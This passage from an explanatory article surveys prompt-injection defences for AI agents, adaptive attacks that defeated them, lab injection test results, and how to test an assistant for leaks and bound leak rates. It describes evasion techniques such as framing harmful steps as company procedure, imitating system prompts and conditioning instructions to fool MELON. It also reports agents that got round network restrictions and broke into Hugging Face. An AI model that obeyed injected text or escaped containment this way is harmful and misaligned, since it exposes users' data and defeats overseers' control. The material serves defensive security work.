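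Other detectors rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system treats the document as hostile. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent repeats a tool call from the first run, the document probably caused that call. MELON therefore tests what influenced a call, which is closer to robust declassification than judging whether a sentence looks suspicious.

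### Attacks designed against the defence

A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks, usually ones that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Each round of their automated attacks proposes some texts, scores how well each one works against the defended model, and uses the best to produce the next batch. One version had a language model suggest changes to earlier attempts. Another used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the attacks, and a third used the target model's internal calculations. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences by hand in a competition.

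These are the results for the defences against prompt injection for which they give a success rate:

| Defence | Method | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Input classifiers | Above 90% |
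| PIGuard | Input classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with another request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the first two defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The remaining defences did no better. The attacks on StruQ, another trained model, succeeded every time, often by imitating a system prompt. Attacks also got past Data Sentinel every time, and past two defences against jailbreaks in at least 96 per cent of cases.

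Many successful texts looked nothing like an attack because they presented the harmful step as something the user's own task required, such as a company procedure. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, and a classifier can't block such text without also blocking many genuine procedures. An attacker who knew how MELON worked evaded it by making the instruction apply only when the agent was not summarising, so the second run looked clean.

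On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as a human success if any one participant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a lot of computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score. A stranger sending one email has neither advantage. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a near-zero success rate on fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. None of the 12 defences enforces a label policy in code the way FIDES does, so the study doesn't show whether such checks would withstand these attacks.

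### What the laboratories measured

A system card is a laboratory's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, since succeeded by Fable 5.2, covers four kinds of agent work. The table compares Fable 5.1 with the earlier Opus 5. The first row shows the percentage chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The other rows show the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

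| Test | Attempts | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from public competitions | 15 | 4.8% | 1.0% | – |
| Coding, first attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
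| Computer use | 200 per scenario | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 10 per scenario | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The security firm Gray Swan supplied the attacks in the first row, choosing 1,804 that had worked on several models. Its attack program, Shade, ran the coding and computer-use tests. For the first coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged on the new models. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks.

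The stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21 per cent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The number of scenarios with at least one success matters more than the success rate when a thief needs to succeed only once.

Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because real attackers don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk being detected with every attempt. This is reasonable for one company's private system, but anyone can practise on a widely sold product using their own account.

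Nearly all of Fable 5.1's weakness in coding came from another safety measure. When a classifier suspected a dangerous cybersecurity request, it passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier decided which requests Fable 5.1 received, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. Customers get the system with this fallback.

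Test results also change when the set of attacks changes. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a July figure for Opus 5 of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts on the competition attacks. By September the figure was 4.8 per cent, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. The later test also used the fallback, which may account for part of the change.

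The zero for browsing comes from auto mode, the strongest set of safeguards. But the researchers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, not auto mode, so this was not an adaptive test of the safeguards.

Other laboratories had published less. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of agent work and that Google gave no injection results for Gemini 3.

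Independent tests partly fill this gap. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the tracker itself and has editorial control, although it also does private testing for laboratories. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, compared with 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that relies on the model alone can therefore lose most of its protection when it switches models.

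### Testing an assistant for leaks

A company can't use a system card to determine how often its email assistant will leak confidential data, because the company's tools, data and policy differ from those in the card's tests. The company needs to test its whole system.

The tester first fills an invented mailbox with secrets, such as random door codes, and puts each code in only one email. If a code turns up in a web request, the tester knows which email it came from. Random codes are easy to search for, but much confidential information is ordinary prose, so the tester should also plant invented facts, such as a colleague's diagnosis, and decide before the test which statements would reveal them.

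Next, the tester decides what the attacker may write and see. For this assistant, an outsider could send emails and invitations, and could see any replies, shared events and requests to their own web server. The tester must also state how many attempts the attacker gets and how much the attacker knows about the defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers full details of the defences, so that a good result doesn't depend on a secret design that a real attacker might discover.

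The attackers then develop their attacks against the finished defence, both with automated tools and by hand. If the developers fix a weakness, the attackers need another turn, because reusing the old attacks would be a static test that isn't adapted to the new defence.

Tests must also count partial disclosure. If half the digits of a door code leak, a search for the whole code misses the leak, but the attacker has far fewer codes left to try. The tester should check every output channel, including DNS lookups and the order of requests, not just the reply.

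The tester can use the comparison behind robust declassification to detect data leaked by the assistant's choices. Suppose two mailboxes differ only in whether Bob is looking for another job. The tester runs the assistant on each mailbox, once with a hostile email and once with a harmless one, and repeats this many times because the model's answers vary. Someone who sees only what the attacker would see then guesses which mailbox the assistant had.

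If nothing leaks, about half the guesses will be right. Suppose that 65 of 100 are right with the hostile email but only 50 with the harmless one. The hostile email has then released information, even if no message mentions Bob. If a guess is right with probability q for either mailbox, and the two are equally likely, each guess carries

```
1 + q · log₂ q + (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q) bits
```

For q = 0.65, this is only 0.07 bits. But an attacker who repeats the attack 51 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99 per cent of the time, if the runs are independent.

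A program can search a model's output for a leaked code, but a person or another model has to judge whether a sentence reveals a diagnosis. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be fooled too, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. A tester should also read a sample of the attacks marked as failures, since a judge can miss leaks.

Finally, the tester measures how much useful work the defence prevents, since an assistant can avoid every leak by refusing every request. The tester should run the same ordinary tasks with and without the defence, count the approvals employees had to give, and include tasks in which a document legitimately determines the next step. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks largely lack such tasks.

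### How much a clean result proves

If a test finds no leaks, the true leak rate may still be above zero. The 95 per cent Wilson interval gives a range of rates that fit the result. If p̂ is the observed rate, p the true rate and n the number of independent cases, the ends of the interval satisfy

```
(p̂ − p)² = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / n
```

With no leaks, p̂ is zero. Dividing both sides by p and solving gives the upper bound:

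```
p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)
```

| Independent cases without a leak | Upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 8.8% |
| 97 | 3.8% |
| 291 | 1.3% |
| 380 | 1.0% |
| 3,840 | 0.1% |

(A common shortcut, 3/n, is a one-sided limit and comes out slightly lower.)

A tester who runs each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks three times has 291 results, but claiming the bound of 1.3 per cent would be misleading because all three runs of a task use the same tools and planted text. If a badly written attack fails once, it will probably fail all three times, so the second and third runs add little information about other attacks.

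Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between runs of the same case. For k cases with m runs each, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is roughly

```
m · k / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)
```

This gives 291 if ρ is 0, 97 if ρ is 1, and about 146 if ρ is 0.5, where the bound is 2.6 per cent. But if no run leaked, all the results are identical and the tester cannot estimate ρ. The safe choice is then to count 97 cases and report a bound of 3.8 per cent. For the same reason, the zeros in 141 runs that Garby and colleagues report for several agents should count as 47 cases, which gives a bound of 7.6 per cent rather than 2.7. Repeated runs are still useful because they can expose an occasional leak.

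A small leak rate also matters more when an attacker can keep trying, for example to extract a memorised passage. If each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts can expect five leaks on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the leak rate per attempt has to be about 0.01 per cent. A tester would need roughly 38,400 independent cases without a leak to support a claim that the rate is that low.

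Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. Some scenarios are probably much easier to break than others, so assuming independence overstates the average risk. The calculation is still a fair guide for a company whose own setup is relatively weak.

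These calculations cover only chance variation among attacks like those in the test, so they can't predict what a better attacker will do. Opus 5's result in coding rose from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent because the attacker changed, and no confidence interval around the first figure would have included the second.

### Whether to rely on the model or the system

Some people at the laboratories think that hardened models with safeguards can now provide most of the defense. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that combining Opus 5, probes and auto mode reduces the success rate of prompt injection to "~0". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a similarly optimistic assessment, based on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

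Models have become more resistant to attack. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that, with 200 attempts, computer-use attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In September, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. The tests may not be identical, but the difference is large. A robust model also protects tasks that strict label checks would block, such as following the instructions in a file.

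The drawbacks of system-level defences support this view. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those controlling the agent's actions either cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Text filters were cheaper but did not reliably protect against more sophisticated attacks.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the opposite position, that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security outside it. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around a model's own separation of instructions and data. A program that checks each action against an explicit policy reaches the same decision however persuasive the attacker's text was. If developers tighten that policy by removing a permission and changing nothing else, everything it blocked before stays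 blocked, a guarantee that retraining a model does not offer.

One objection to containment is that a sufficiently capable model will break out. In July 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the containment was incomplete because nothing checked what the service did for the agents. This answers the claim that containment can't work in principle, but developers would still have to find every indirect route, which is hard, as the leaks through Bing and DNS also showed.

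Users give instructions in ordinary language, which must be turned into formal policy rules. Current systems that do this generally rely on a language model and don't verify the result. If the model writes a rule that is too permissive, the program will enforce it as written.

The evidence favors system-level controls for releases that a policy can describe precisely. If the code never lets the assistant send a salary sheet to an outsider, a stronger attacker doesn't change the outcome, whereas the coding tests show how much a stronger attacker can change a model's leak rate. Protection depends more on the model when the policy permits an action but can't check its content, as with a summary for Maria. In those cases, a lower attack success rate means fewer harmful summaries, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular summary is safe.

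The labs already combine both approaches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes training against prompt injection alongside an isolated environment and configurable network access. Microsoft uses spotlighting and classifiers and has also developed FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.
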